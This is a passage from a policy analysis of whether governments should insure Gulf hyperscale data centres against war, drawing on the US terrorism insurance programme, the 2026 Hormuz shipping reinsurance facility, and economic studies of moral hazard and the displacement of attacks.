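- Each insurer bears a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums from the previous year in the types of insurance that the Act covers.
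- The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that deductible.
- Once insured losses for the year exceed $100 billion, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything for the excess.

Suppose a bomb like the one Seth Pendley planned for Amazon's data centre in Virginia did $1 billion of damage, and one insurer with $2 billion in annual premiums covered the whole site. The insurer would pay the owner $1 billion and bear the first $400 million as its deductible. The government would reimburse 80% of the remaining $600 million, or $480 million, leaving the insurer with a loss of $520 million.

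The Treasury must then recover 140% of its outlay, or $672 million, through surcharges on commercial insurance policies across the country. For an attack of this size, the programme therefore works like a loan to the insurance industry that other policyholders repay. The amount the Treasury must recover falls as the industry's own share of the losses grows, and reaches zero when that share hits a threshold of about $53.3 billion for 2025. Above that threshold, the Treasury may choose whether to recover its money.

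Operators that insure themselves through a captive could get much more from the programme. A captive that charged its parent company $50 million a year would have a deductible of only $10 million. After the same $1 billion attack, it would pay the deductible plus a fifth of the remaining loss, about $208 million in all, and the government would pay $792 million. Captives take part on a large scale. Webel puts their terrorism premiums at $8.7 billion from the start of the programme to 2019.

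#### War and places abroad

The programme covers damage only within the United States, except for American airlines, certain American ships and the premises of US diplomatic missions, which it also covers abroad. It could not have paid for damage to Amazon's buildings in the Gulf, regardless of who attacked them or why.

The war exclusion in the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act is narrower than those in most private policies. It applies only to acts committed in the course of a war declared by Congress, which last declared one in 1942. If Iranian agents had bombed a data centre in Virginia in March 2026, the exclusion would not have stopped the Treasury Secretary from certifying the attack as an act of terrorism. To be certified, the attack would still have had to be an attempt to coerce the American public or to influence the government by coercion.

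Certification might not have helped the owner much, because the government only shares losses that a private policy covers, and most property policies exclude undeclared war too. If the insurer successfully invoked that exclusion, it would owe nothing and the Treasury would have nothing to reimburse. The Congressional Research Service warns of the same problem with nuclear, chemical and biological attacks, which private policies may also exclude. Insurers do not always use their exclusions, though. Webel notes that after 11 September they generally did not argue that the attacks were war.

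#### What the programme has achieved

No Treasury Secretary has ever certified an attack under the Act, so the programme has paid nothing. President Obama called the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing an act of terror, but it did not qualify because losses on the relevant types of insurance did not reach $5 million.

The programme has mainly affected what insurers sell. Among clients of the broker Marsh, 27% bought terrorism cover in 2003 and 58% in 2005. The national figure is now about 60% to 80%, depending on the measure. According to broker data that Webel cites, the median price fell from over 7% of the property premium in 2003 to around 3% a decade later. Treasury estimates that insurers collected $68.3 billion for terrorism cover from 2003 to 2023.

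The Act's benefit to the wider economy is less certain. Lenders often require insurance, so it was reasonable to worry that a lack of terrorism cover would hold up construction. A property industry survey in 2002 found $15.5 billion of projects stalled or cancelled for this reason. But in 2005 the Congressional Budget Office found that the Act had had little measurable effect on office construction or construction jobs, though it acknowledged that other changes in the economy might have hidden an effect.

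Congress intended the programme to last three years but has renewed it four times, once after letting it lapse for 12 days. It now runs to the end of 2027. A bill to renew it a fifth time, to 2034, passed the Senate by unanimous consent in September 2026 and the House on 8 December, by 379 votes to 23 according to LegiList's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026). *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk* (Hemenway, 2026) reported that the bill then needed only President Trump's signature. The bill makes no other change, so the territorial limits would stay in place for another eight years.

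After riots in American cities in the late 1960s, Congress set up an earlier federal scheme, which reinsured property insurers against riot damage. Private reinsurers eventually returned to the market, and the scheme closed in 1985. Private reinsurers could compete with it because it charged insurers a premium, but no private company can undercut the government's reinsurance under TRIA, which costs insurers nothing in advance.

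### Schemes in Britain and Ukraine

Britain responded to Irish Republican Army bombings by creating Pool Re, a mutual company that insurers own and the government backs. Ukraine has had to insure property under bombardment. World Finance's *The business of insuring conflict* describes several arrangements there that share the risk among private companies, foreign institutions and the state.

| Scheme | The state's role | What it covers | Limits |
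|---|---|---|---|
| Pool Re, Britain | Guarantees a reinsurer that private insurers own | Terrorism, but not war | The government pays only if Pool Re's own funds run out |
| Cover for ships using Ukrainian ports | Ukraine and Britain back policies from Lloyd's insurers | War damage to ships, and owners' liabilities to crews and others | $50 million for the ship and $50 million for liabilities |
| Facility by Aon and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development | A bank that governments own helps reinsure Ukrainian insurers | Some war damage to businesses on land | €110 million in total; one insurer planned up to $500,000 per property |
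| Ukrainian government scheme | Takes risks that private insurers decline | Larger properties, and those near the front | Begins where private limits end |

The insurer in the third row, INGO, will not cover property within 100 kilometres of the fighting, because most drones and rockets reach no further. It suspends existing cover if the front comes within 50 kilometres. This rule works only where the front line is stable and weapons are short-range. It would be little use in the Gulf, where Iran can strike its neighbours' cities from its own territory.

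Ship insurance is the most encouraging of these cases. After Russia's invasion, the price of insuring a voyage to Ukraine rose from almost nothing to 3% of the ship's value, and briefly to 5%. It had settled at 3% when a Russian strike on a ship at Odesa threatened to push it up again, and the two governments then backed the new policies. World Finance puts Ukraine's exports at up to about 90% of their pre-war level. Insurance accounts for only part of this recovery, since some goods left by land or through ports on the Danube. Ukraine had also opened a shipping corridor along the western shore of the Black Sea, close to the relative safety of Romanian waters, so owners who bought the insurance already considered the voyage possible.

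### The shipping facility of 2026

In March 2026 the United States tried to revive shipping in the Strait of Hormuz with state reinsurance. This is the closest recent test of Harding's insurance proposal, because it began within days of the first strikes on Amazon in the same war. On 3 March President Trump ordered the U.S. International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) to insure all Gulf shipping at "a very reasonable price". DFC is a federal agency that finances private investment abroad and insures it against political risks such as war and expropriation.

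Three days later DFC pledged $20 billion. This was almost ten times its largest existing commitment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DFC Shipping Reinsurance Facility* (2026). Within about a month, American insurers including AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and Travelers had joined, and the total reached $40 billion, half of it private.

The insurer Chubb ran the facility. Chubb (2026) said it would set prices and terms, issue the policies, take on risk and manage claims. The policies would cover ships, their cargoes and the owners' liabilities. DFC would help bring in other reinsurers and set some of the criteria that ships had to meet. An owner whose tanker burned would therefore claim from Chubb, which would collect from its reinsurers, including DFC.

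#### Why nobody bought the cover

*Washington's $40 billion Hormuz insurance fix* (Sellers, 2026) reported that the facility had written no policies by mid-May. One obstacle was that the policies applied only to ships under US naval escort, and the Navy had guided just two ships through the strait, in a short operation in early May called Project Freedom. Chubb's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, told investors on 22 April that the government had wanted to provide convoys but that this had "yet to occur". A Chubb spokesperson gave the same explanation in Sellers's *Washington misread Hormuz* (2026).

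The London insurance market gave a different reason: shipowners could already buy war cover, although it had become very expensive. Before the war, insuring a passage through the strait cost roughly 0.1% of the ship's value. By March it cost 2% to 3%, or up to $3 million for a $100 million tanker. Quotes for the largest tankers with American connections ranged from $10 million to $14 million.

Three weeks into the war, the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's, said it was "not accurate" to blame a lack of affordable cover for the halt in traffic. In its survey, 88% of Lloyd's marine war insurers were still willing to cover ships, and over 90% still offered cargo cover. Brokers and underwriters said that owners and captains were staying away because they feared for their crews. A broker at Gallagher told World Finance that the captain makes the final decision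 on whether to sail, and that crews now follow news of attacks as they happen.

These witnesses all work in a market that a cheap government scheme would compete with, and the survey measured willingness to sell cover, not actual sales. There was also some disruption. The World Economic Forum's *How war in the Middle East is turning governments into insurers* (2026) cites an estimate by JPMorgan analysts that ships in the Gulf needed $352 billion of cover that private markets no longer provided. That is more than $1 billion for each of the 329 ships in the estimate, about ten times the value of the tanker in the example above, so most of it must be for liabilities and pollution. The estimate measures the ships' total need, not the cover that owners had tried and failed to buy.

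The Congressional Research Service, which has no commercial interest in insurance, supports most of the market's account. It found that major insurers cancelled policies when the war began and then returned with more expensive or more limited cover, and that shipping companies were reluctant to risk their crews whether or not they had insurance. The lack of buyers is still weak evidence about demand, because the facility's policies took effect only under escort and so were never properly tested. With regular convoys, some owners might have sailed, and the price of Chubb's policies would then have mattered.

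DFC did not accept that it had solved the wrong problem. A spokesperson said the facility would provide its $40 billion of cover "if needed" to help restore trade through the strait, but did not say when the escorts would begin.

#### What has happened since May

Private insurers also added capacity. In April Beazley, an insurer at Lloyd's, announced a group offering $1 billion of marine war-risk cover. In June Lloyd's and Chubb launched another (Cueto, 2026, *Lloyd's, Chubb launch Hormuz war risk cover*), which offered up to $200 million each for ships, liabilities and cargo. Chubb led both the government's facility and this private alternative, which shipowners could use without waiting for a convoy.

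Prices in the region had by then fallen to between 0.8% and 1.5% of a ship's value, though crossings of the strait remained the hardest to price. The improvement was short-lived. At the end of June, with the ceasefire in trouble, *War-risk insurance braces for prolonged elevated premiums as Hormuz ceasefire buckles* (Recamara, 2026) described premiums for the strait as close to record highs. The DFC facility still had its private backers, but it is not publicly known whether the facility has written any policies since May.

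By September marine insurers faced a $2 billion bill from the conflict, according to Sellers's *Marine insurers count $2bn bill* (2026), but the market had stayed open. Some tankers were crossing again despite the danger. In October Longley's *No Lights, No Radio* (2026) described a captain who saw an explosion ahead and had to steer a 300-metre ship around the vessel in front. Owners and crews who made such crossings accepted the risk without the protection that DFC's policies required.

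The market's explanation does not apply easily to data centres. A tanker can wait in port until its crew feels safe, but a data centre cannot move, and most of its value remains exposed after the staff leave. Its owner was also much more likely to face a shortage of insurance. The escort condition is more relevant to data centres, because the government made its insurance depend on military protection that it then did not provide. A scheme that required air defences around each data centre could fail for the same reason.

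### Could DFC insure a data centre in the Gulf?

Congress renewed and expanded the statute that gives DFC its powers in 2025. The agency may now carry up to $205 billion of total exposure, more than three times the old limit. At the end of 2025 it had used about $42 billion, of which only about $1 billion was political risk insurance. Most of the unused capacity is not available for rich countries.

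Congress allowed DFC to support projects in some high-income economies, but capped that support at $20.5 billion, 10% of DFC's overall limit. The UAE and Bahrain are high-income economies, as are most of the countries whose exports pass through the strait, so the shipping facility may count against the same cap. If all $20 billion of it did, $500 million would remain for everything else, enough to cover one sixth of a $3 billion data centre.

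DFC has some discretion over this sum. The Congressional Research Service notes that DFC could classify a voyage by the country of origin, the destination, the ship's flag or the home of the shipping company. A different classification might free part of the ceiling, and so would closing an unused facility. But even if the whole $20.5 billion were available, one of the largest new data-centre campuses, worth $20 billion or more, could use up nearly all of it.

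Applicants must also show that they looked for private finance first and could not get enough. Shipowners would have found that difficult in 2026 because private insurers offered cover throughout. The owner of a Gulf data centre would have a much stronger case, given the shortage of war cover in April.

The agency's development mandate is a bigger obstacle. By law, DFC must give priority to poorer countries and assess what each project contributes to development. A local company building a data centre in a lower-income country might easily meet these requirements. Amazon, with its vast budget for new infrastructure, would find it harder to explain why its data centres in the UAE should come first. It could argue that banks and public services there depend on them. DFC also has some latitude because it exists partly to advance US foreign policy.

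DFC can take more than a year to screen an application and bring it to its board, and the agency lost a quarter of its staff in 2025. An operator would therefore need to arrange cover well before a war. DFC took only three days to announce the shipping facility, but in early May the Congressional Research Service still described the application portal as forthcoming.

Large claims would also test the agency's finances. In a letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026), Senator Jeanne Shaheen pointed out that DFC's account for paying claims held far less than $20 billion. Policyholders would still get their money, because DFC can borrow from the Treasury and the US government backs every valid claim. Taxpayers would pay whatever the premiums did not cover. Shaheen also asked whether insuring Gulf oil exports would mainly benefit China, their largest buyer. A similar question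 would arise about insuring a data centre whose customers include foreign governments and companies.

Under present law, DFC could therefore probably insure part of a Gulf data centre, or a few smaller ones, if it accepted the development case and had room under the ceiling. It could not insure the hyperscale operators' Gulf sites for close to their full value unless Congress raised the limit for high-income countries.

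## Whether the state should insure hyperscale data centres against war

Supporters of a state backstop have to explain why taxpayers should share losses that would otherwise fall on some of the world's richest companies. Their case rests on four claims: private insurers cannot carry the risk of war, operators or their lenders will leave dangerous places if they cannot get cover, the public loses more than the operator when a data centre goes down, and the state can bear the loss more cheaply than a company can. Harding's CSIS commentary relies mostly on the fear that companies will withdraw.

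### Whether private insurers can carry the risk

Fire insurance is cheap because most fires happen independently. If an insurer covers 1,000 buildings worth $10 million each, and each has a 1% chance of burning down in a given year, it expects ten fires and $100 million of claims a year, and will almost never see more than 20 fires. Suppose instead that the danger is a war that comes once in 30 years on average and destroys 300 of these buildings. The average loss is still ten buildings a year, but the insurer pays nothing for decades and then owes $3 billion within weeks. It has to keep that money available the whole time. If investors want an extra 5% a year for leaving $3 billion at risk, this alone costs $150 million a year, more than the average annual claims.

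According to *Insurance in Times of War* (Stempel and Knutsen, 2022), war upsets assumptions that insurers rely on. Insurers expect the risks in a pool to be mostly uncorrelated and losses to arrive with some regularity. They also prefer to pay claims gradually, because they earn investment income on the premiums in the meantime. With data centres, an insurer may not know how closely its own policies are connected. James Nelson of the broker Lockton said that one company could insure a building for its landlord and the chips inside for the tenant without noticing the overlap (Snape, 2026, *Data center buildout pushing insurers toward reinsurance and global capacity*).

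The chance of a war is also much harder to estimate than the chance of a fire. Insurance Day's *Insurers should adopt new models for data centre attacks* reports that the analytics firm Synthetik has proposed engineering-based estimates of the worst probable damage. Such models could predict the damage a drone would do to a cooling plant, but not the chance that someone will launch one, which depends on governments and can change overnight. The danger to a building in Dubai rose sharply on 28 February 2026 because of decisions in Washington and Jerusalem that no underwriter could foresee or influence.

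*Insuring Against Terrorism* (Smetters, 2005) argued that the state need not step in, because private markets could absorb a terrorism loss ten times as large as that of 11 September 2001, and probably war losses as well. Kent Smetters, an economist, had taken part in the US Treasury's first talks with insurers after the attacks. He noted that American capital markets routinely gained or lost $100 billion in a day, that investors backed new companies with no track record, and that insurers covered satellites before they had useful statistics on them. Government decisions also affect risk in other insurance markets. American courts rewrote the rules on pollution and product liability, causing large losses for many insurers at once, yet the liability insurance market survived. Smetters blamed the shortage of terrorism cover on taxes that made it expensive for insurers to hold spare capital,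 and on state rules that discouraged them from passing catastrophe risk to investors.

Smetters also described a way to insure against attacks whose probability is unknown. Large companies with good credit can agree to share losses after an attack instead of paying premiums beforehand, so they need to know only how risky their buildings are compared with each other. If a building in Washington is 100 times as likely to be attacked as one in Des Moines, its owner agrees to pay 100 times as large a share per dollar of cover, whatever the true chance of an attack.

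The companies on Iran's target list could form a pool like this. If they split a $6 billion loss in proportion to the number of sites the list gives for each, Amazon and Microsoft would each pay about $1.03 billion and Nvidia about $620 million. The pool would work well if an enemy hit one member but badly if it hit all of them, since each would then mostly be paying for its own damage. Small developers need a pool more than these companies do, but they would struggle to join because the other members could not rely on them to pay.

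Events in the Gulf support Smetters on how much money is available but not on whether its owners will risk it. Reinsurers were well capitalised in April 2026 but still offered very little war cover. Such shortages tend to ease. Smetters notes that the capacity to insure catastrophes doubled within five years of Hurricane Andrew in 1992, and terrorism reinsurance was becoming easier to buy by May 2003. But a developer that must satisfy its lender this year cannot wait that long. The market for war cover is also small. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites an estimate of close to $1 billion a year for the world's war-risk premiums, so a single $6 billion loss would equal about six years of premiums.

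Private insurers can therefore carry some war risk, but probably not enough for a large campus during a war. This supports temporary state cover for losses above what private insurers will cover, but not a permanent scheme that would discourage them from returning to the market.

### Whether operators or lenders would withdraw

Amazon could pay to repair a badly damaged campus from its ordinary budget. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the company expected to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, so a $6 billion loss would equal about ten days of that spending. *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (Newsroom America, 2026) puts its operating cash flow over the previous 12 months at $168.3 billion. Spending on its building programme exceeded that cash flow by $42.4 billion, so Amazon might have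 to borrow the cost of repairs or postpone a project elsewhere, but neither would threaten its survival.

In economic theory, a company like Amazon also has little reason to insure. Its shareholders mostly own many other stocks, so they have already spread the risk of losing one site. Smetters identifies two main reasons why such companies buy insurance anyway. It lowers the risk of bankruptcy, which worries staff, suppliers and creditors, and it stops investors from mistaking bad luck for bad management. The second reason doesn't apply to a missile strike, because investors wouldn't blame managers for it. But assessing risks and settling claims can take up a third or more of a commercial premium. Going without cover may therefore be sensible, and it doesn't by itself show that the market has failed.

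Amazon has behaved much as this theory predicts. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AWS CEO Remains Bullish on Middle East Despite Drone Strikes* reported that the head of AWS was still confident about the region after the attacks. Amazon (2026) announced that AWS's worldwide sales grew 39.3% in the third quarter, the fastest rate in nearly five years, although both damaged regions were out of service. A company can stay in the Gulf and still quietly put its next campus in India, but there is no public evidence that Amazon made staying conditional on government insurance.

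A developer whose main asset is one campus is in a much weaker position. Snape (2026), in *The coverage ceiling arrives for hyperscale data centers*, explains that the developer bears the risk on any value insurers will not cover, which affects the credit rating of the project's debt. Delpuech (2026), in *Viewpoint*, expects that lenders may come to favour assets whose owners can credibly restore them after a loss. For a site within range of Iranian missiles, lenders could charge a higher interest rate, require the developer to put in more of its own money, or refuse the loan.

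After 11 September, banks were less strict about terrorism insurance than the property industry had feared. In a Federal Reserve survey of April 2002, which Smetters cites, almost three quarters of American banks said they required it on fewer than 10% of their loans for prominent or busy commercial buildings. When a borrower could not get the required cover, banks most often asked for more collateral or accepted partial cover. Six large insurers and reinsurers founded a company in June 2002 to sell terrorism cover for property, but it closed within a year because too few owners wanted the cover.

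However, those banks had spread their lending over many buildings, and about 70% said such properties backed less than 5% of their commercial property loans. The debt on a $20 billion campus is much more concentrated. Lenders in 2002 were also worried about an attack that might never be repeated, whereas Iran has hit sites in Bahrain several times. Bisnow's *Data Center Development Races On Despite Mounting Insurance Risks* describes builders pressing ahead despite strained insurance, but it concerns storms in the United States, where demand for computing is enormous and data centres are not under missile attack.

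There is therefore good reason to fear that developers who rely on borrowed money will withdraw, but little reason to fear that hyperscale operators will. Withdrawal is also not always a loss. If a campus would be profitable in Bahrain only because American taxpayers carried the risk of war, it may be better to build it somewhere safer.

### What the public loses when a data centre fails

When the strikes of March 2026 interrupted banking and payments, AWS's contracts left most of the cost with its customers and the people they served. A shop that couldn't take card payments lost a day's sales and had no claim against Amazon. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality. Operators will tend to spend too little on preventing it because they do not bear it.

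This is a strong argument for public involvement but a weak one for insuring buildings. An insurance payout for a new data centre doesn't help the shop on the day of the attack, and repairs take months, so they come too late to help much. Spending public money on keeping payment systems running from another country would reduce the public's losses far more directly.

#### How protecting one target can endanger another

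One owner's protection can also affect the danger to others. *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism* (Lakdawalla and Zanjani, 2002; final version in the *Journal of Public Economics*, 2005) bases an unusual argument for subsidised insurance on this effect.

Their model has a group of attackers, who could be terrorists, criminals or soldiers, with limited resources to divide among several targets. The chance of a successful attack on target *i* is ρ(sᵢ, rᵢ). It falls with sᵢ, the owner's spending on protection, and rises with rᵢ, the resources the attackers devote to that target. Each additional unit raises the chance by less than the one before. To do the most damage, the attackers divide their resources so that one more unit would add the same expected damage at every target. If one owner then buys better protection, resources used against that site do less damage, so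 the attackers move some to the other targets.

Protecting one data centre can shift an attack to another. Suppose an attacker has 20 drones and two data centres to choose from, each worth $1 billion and each with 40 units of protection. The chance of destroying a site is the number of drones sent there divided by the sum of that number and the site's units of protection. The attacker does best by sending ten drones to each, and each site faces a 20% chance of destruction. If the first owner raises its protection to 90 units, the attacker does best by sending all 20 drones to the second site. The first owner's risk falls to zero, but the second owner's rises to 33%.

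The first owner's expected loss has fallen by $200 million, but the two owners' combined expected loss has fallen by only $67 million, from $400 million to $333 million. If the additional protection cost $100 million, the first owner would buy it, although the two together would be $33 million worse off. Lakdawalla and Zanjani call this shift of attacks displacement. In their model, protection also deters some attackers, who turn to peaceful activities when violence becomes less productive. In the basic version, displacement still outweighs deterrence for the other targets.

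The best policy would be to tax the harmful kinds of protection directly, but a government often can't do this because it can hardly distinguish a company that avoids a city for fear of attack from one that never wanted to build there. It can subsidise insurance instead. Insured owners have less reason to protect themselves. This moral hazard is usually the main objection to insurance, but here it is the reason to subsidise it, because it reduces wasteful protection. In this model, the first dollars of subsidy do more good than harm even if the insurance market works perfectly.

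Lakdawalla and Zanjani add that self-protection can damage a shared good such as national prestige, for instance when companies abandon a city centre and seem to give in to terrorists. Harding similarly worries about technology companies refusing to serve customers and soldiers in dangerous places. Insurance that persuades an operator to stay could therefore have a public value greater than the value of the building.

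The conclusion depends on whether attackers can tell well-protected targets from others. If they cannot, protecting one target doesn't divert them to its neighbour. It may even benefit everyone by making attacks less rewarding on average, provided the attackers have some interest in peaceful alternatives. The best policy is then the opposite, a tax on insurance to encourage more protection. If attackers instead always choose the weakest target, owners compete endlessly to be slightly better protected than one another. In the model, only full and free insurance for everyone would end that competition.

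Visible defences such as anti-drone guns and blast walls may well lead an attacker to send a drone to a competitor's site or a hotel instead. Copies of data in another country are hidden protection, and they reduce the damage from an attack rather than its chance of success. They also help customers, which weakens the case for discouraging protection. The model therefore gives some support to insurance that makes owners less eager for visible defences, but none to insurance that makes anyone less careful about backups.

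Iran may not fit the model well. It hit sites in Bahrain in July, when the AWS region there was already offline, so it probably did not choose targets only to cause more disruption. It may have wanted to prevent repairs or send a political message. Displacement is a plausible risk in the Gulf, but the record is too short to measure it.

### Whether the state can bear the loss more cheaply

A government can pay a very large claim without holding money in reserve, because it can borrow at once and repay the debt from taxes over many years. This avoids much of the cost of capital that makes private war cover expensive. It also spreads the loss across generations, which private insurers find hard to do. Smetters thinks this is probably the best argument for state involvement, but warns that the right policy might still be very different from subsidised insurance.

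State insurance saves only the cost of keeping money ready to pay claims. It doesn't reduce the damage from an attack, and low premiums shift the cost of that damage from the operator to the taxpayer. Smetters cites another economist's estimate that a programme like TRIA would cost the government about $6 billion on average, or $92,000 for each job saved.

A government may also know more than an insurer about coming attacks. Smetters doubted that this helps much with terrorism, since insurers and academics had discussed most of the relevant dangers before 11 September. But a government does know more than insurers about a war it plans to start. In February 2026 American officials knew much more than any underwriter about the chance of strikes on Iran. They could hardly have used this knowledge to set premiums, however, because a sudden rise in the price of cover in the Gulf would have warned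 Iran. Stopping sales would have given the same warning, so to avoid it the government would have had to keep selling insurance at a price it knew was too low.

Another reason for a formal scheme is that the state may end up paying anyway. Congress compensated owners in the Philippines after 1945 although most had paid no premium. If companies expect a rescue, they have less reason to buy insurance, and the state collects no premiums before it pays. Smetters thought legislators would be less generous to a large corporation that had chosen to go uninsured than to flooded homeowners, except after an extreme disaster. That seems right for Amazon, but a government might find it harder to refuse a local company that ran the country's payment systems.

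The state's advantage is therefore that it could pay for rebuilding immediately and recover the money from operators over the following decade, much as TRIA recovers its costs from policyholders. This would meet a developer's urgent need for cash and leave most of the long-run cost with the industry.

### Moral hazard and three ways to limit it

An operator with war insurance may build in a more dangerous place, crowd more buildings onto one site or delay moving its equipment out. The usual remedies are to leave part of the loss with the operator, to charge more for greater risk and to attach security conditions.

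A retention gives the operator a reason to prevent small losses, but it may do little about large ones. Suppose an operator bears the first $1 billion of a loss and only 10% of anything above $2.5 billion, and that spacing its buildings further apart would cut the damage in a major attack from $6 billion to $5 billion. An uninsured operator would save $1 billion by doing this, but the insured operator would save only $100 million and the state would save the rest. A retention must therefore come with something that rewards precautions against the worst attacks.

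Premiums can reward operators for reducing risk if they fall when the risk falls, but the form of any subsidy matters. Lakdawalla and Zanjani distinguish between paying a percentage of the premium and paying a fixed amount. Suppose that spacing out a site's buildings cuts its full premium from $100 million to $80 million. If the state pays half of any premium, the operator saves only $10 million. If the state contributes a flat $50 million, the operator saves the full $20 million. A government that wants to make cover affordable without weakening the reward for care should choose the flat contribution.

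Security conditions work best when the operator controls what they require and an inspector can check it. A scheme could require that essential records have a tested copy outside the region, that no single strike could disable the power supply to the whole campus, and that the operator has a plan for shutting down and evacuating. The shipping facility of 2026 made cover depend on naval escorts. A data centre scheme should not make cover depend in the same way on air defences that only a government can supply.

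Conditions on backups and spacing also avoid most of the displacement problem, because they limit damage without signalling to attackers that one site is a harder target than another. Lakdawalla and Zanjani see insurance and public protection as complementary, like deposit insurance and banking regulation in the United States. Regulation alone did not prevent the bank runs of the 1930s, and deposit insurance without adequate regulation did not prevent the collapse of savings institutions in the 1980s.

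### What a scheme might cost

Suppose one attack does $6 billion of damage to a campus worth $20 billion. The operator pays the first $1 billion and private insurers pay the next $1.5 billion. The state pays 90% of the remaining $3.5 billion, and the operator pays the other 10%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that no other loss is possible and that this one has a 2% chance of happening each year.

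| | Operator | Private insurers | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | $1 billion | – | – |
| Next $1.5 billion | – | $1.5 billion | – |
| Remaining $3.5 billion | $0.35 billion | – | $3.15 billion |
| **Total** | **$1.35 billion** | **$1.5 billion** | **$3.15 billion** |
| Average cost per year at a 2% chance | $27 million | $30 million | $63 million |

A premium of $63 million a year would cover the state's average cost, before expenses. There is an 82% chance that ten years would pass without an attack. The scheme would then have collected $630 million and would look very successful, even though a single attack would cost as much as 50 years of premiums.

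Market prices from earlier in the war give some idea of whether $63 million is cheap. The table applies different annual rates to the state's $3.15 billion share. The first rate is a guide price for terrorism cover that Smetters reports from 2003, and the Gulf rates come from Aon's figures.

| Basis of the price | Annual rate | Price of $3.15 billion of cover |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, highest-risk US cities, 2003 | 0.03% | $0.9 million |
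| War and terrorism in the Gulf before the fighting | 0.25% | $7.9 million |
| State scheme at its assumed average cost | 2% | $63 million |
| War and terrorism in the Gulf, April 2026 | 5% | $157.5 million |

The state's price would be eight times the pre-war rate but only 40% of the April rate. Part of the difference from April may reflect the state's lower cost of capital. The rest could mean that insurers thought the annual chance of an attack was much higher than 2%. If the true chance were 5%, a state charging $63 million would lose $94.5 million a year on average. At 20%, its payouts would average $630 million a year. The comparison is rough, because Aon's rates were for policies of up to $100 million, and cover that starts paying only above $2.5 billion would normally cost less per dollar insured.

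The private layer is the most doubtful part of the example. In April Aon could probably arrange only $100 million of war cover for a site, not the $1.5 billion the example assumes. If the state also took 90% of the missing $1.4 billion, its share of the loss would rise to $4.41 billion and its average cost to $88 million a year. The damage could also be much worse than $6 billion. If the whole campus were lost, the state would owe $15.75 billion, about three quarters of what DFC may commit to all high-income countries together.

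#### Several sites on one night

Suppose the scheme insures three such campuses, each with a 2% annual chance of the same $6 billion loss. The state would pay an average of $189 million a year whether or not the attacks are connected. If the attacks were independent, all three campuses would be hit in the same year about once in 125,000 years. If a single war would bring attacks on all three, this would happen once in 50 years, and the state would owe $9.45 billion at once.

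The wording of the retention can raise the state's cost further. If one company owns all three campuses and the policy treats a night of strikes as a single event, the company bears the first $1 billion only once, and private insurers pay their $1.5 billion only once. The state then owes 90% of the remaining $15.5 billion, or $13.95 billion, and its average cost rises to $279 million a year. A separate retention for each site would avoid this increase. The state would also need an annual limit on its total payments, because a long war could bring more than one such night. It would need a rule for dividing the money if claims exceeded that limit.

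### Who should qualify

The case for state cover is strongest for owners that cannot finance their own losses and that run services the public needs. A local developer whose data centre runs systems for banks and hospitals could qualify after showing that private insurers had refused it adequate cover. A large operator could also join, with a retention (the loss it bears before cover begins) that rises with its resources.

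If that retention were 2% of operating cash flow, Amazon would bear about the first $3.4 billion of the loss in the example. With the same private layer above it, the state's share would fall from $3.15 billion to about $1 billion. Amazon might then see little point in joining, which would be a reasonable result and would show that it had never needed the scheme.

Eligibility should depend on what a site does, not on its owner's nationality or fame. Harding's phrase "critical U.S. companies" would cover a Microsoft sales office but could exclude a Bahraini company whose building houses essential servers. The government would also have to decide before an attack which services count as essential, since every owner would claim afterwards that theirs did.

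Members of a state insurance pool should have to pay for their cover. Lakdawalla and Talley, who studied legal liability for terrorist attacks, favour a mutual public insurance pool for potential targets, together with direct compensation for victims. The pool would make likely targets share the cost of a risk that they partly shift onto each other. After 11 September, American insurers lobbied Washington for a pool modelled on Britain's. According to Smetters, their plan included no schedule of payments into the pool, so the government would have been the only party sure to contribute.

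### Whether the host or the home country should pay

The host country gets most of the benefit from a data centre on its territory. Its banks and public services use the computers, and it decides where companies may build and how to defend the site. A local authority can also inspect damage more easily than an agency in Washington can. A Gulf state could set up a compensation fund like Israel's and finance it with a charge on large commercial buildings.

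But a host under attack may have to pay for emergency services and defence just as its oil exports and tax revenue fall. Bahrain would find this much harder than the UAE. The company's home country may also have made the site a target. Iran attacked American companies during a war that the United States helped to start, and said that Amazon supported the American military. It would be hard to argue that Bahrain alone should bear the losses.

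A sensible division would make the host country the main insurer and the home country a reinsurer for part of the largest losses. The home country's share should be larger where its government has asked an operator to keep a site open or uses the site for its own military work. If Washington only wants American companies to compete in the Gulf, it can use ordinary trade finance. Governments have tended to insure things they themselves need. In March 2026, for example, InsuranceAsia News relayed a report that India was considering a $107.5 million war-risk pool for shipments through the Strait of Hormuz.

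### Whether to cover customers' losses

Customers suffered some of the worst losses of 2026, and insurance often does not cover those losses. Claims Journal's *Lack of Proper Insurance Coverage for Data Centers Presents Pitfalls* (2025) warned that an operator could have full cover for its equipment but none for data. Replacing the data can cost more than replacing the servers, and some cyber policies pay for lost data only if somebody has stolen or exposed it.

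Full compensation would nevertheless be a mistake. If 10,000 customers each lost $500,000 in sales and records, their claims would total $5 billion, almost as much as the physical damage in the worked example. Assessors would have to estimate what each business would have earned during the outage. Full compensation would also reward companies for not paying to keep a copy of their data in Europe, since they would recover more slowly and claim more.

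Operators' own lost income raises a similar problem. S&P Global Ratings considers it hard to insure because the cost of downtime depends on computing capacity, power use and connections with other data centres. A hyperscale operator that moves its customers to another region may lose little revenue even if the original building is destroyed. The scheme should not cover this loss, but it could pay a fixed daily amount for a limited number of months to small developers that have debts to service and no other site.

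The state should cover customers' emergency costs of moving essential services and restoring them from backups. It could also offer small businesses and households a modest fixed payment, without requiring proof of lost profits, and finance it separately from the operators' pool. Large customers such as banks can buy their own insurance or keep a copy of their data abroad, and regulators can require them to keep one.

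## Sharing intelligence with data centre operators

Insurance can pay for rebuilding after an attack, but operators have to move staff and data out beforehand. Harding's second proposal, to give critical companies priority access to government intelligence, would help with this if it produced warnings they could use. Intelligence takes several forms, and operators could not use most of them to decide when to empty a building. The CSIS commentary overlooks these differences and treats intelligence as a single supply that the government could increase.

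### Warnings, assessments and data about hacking

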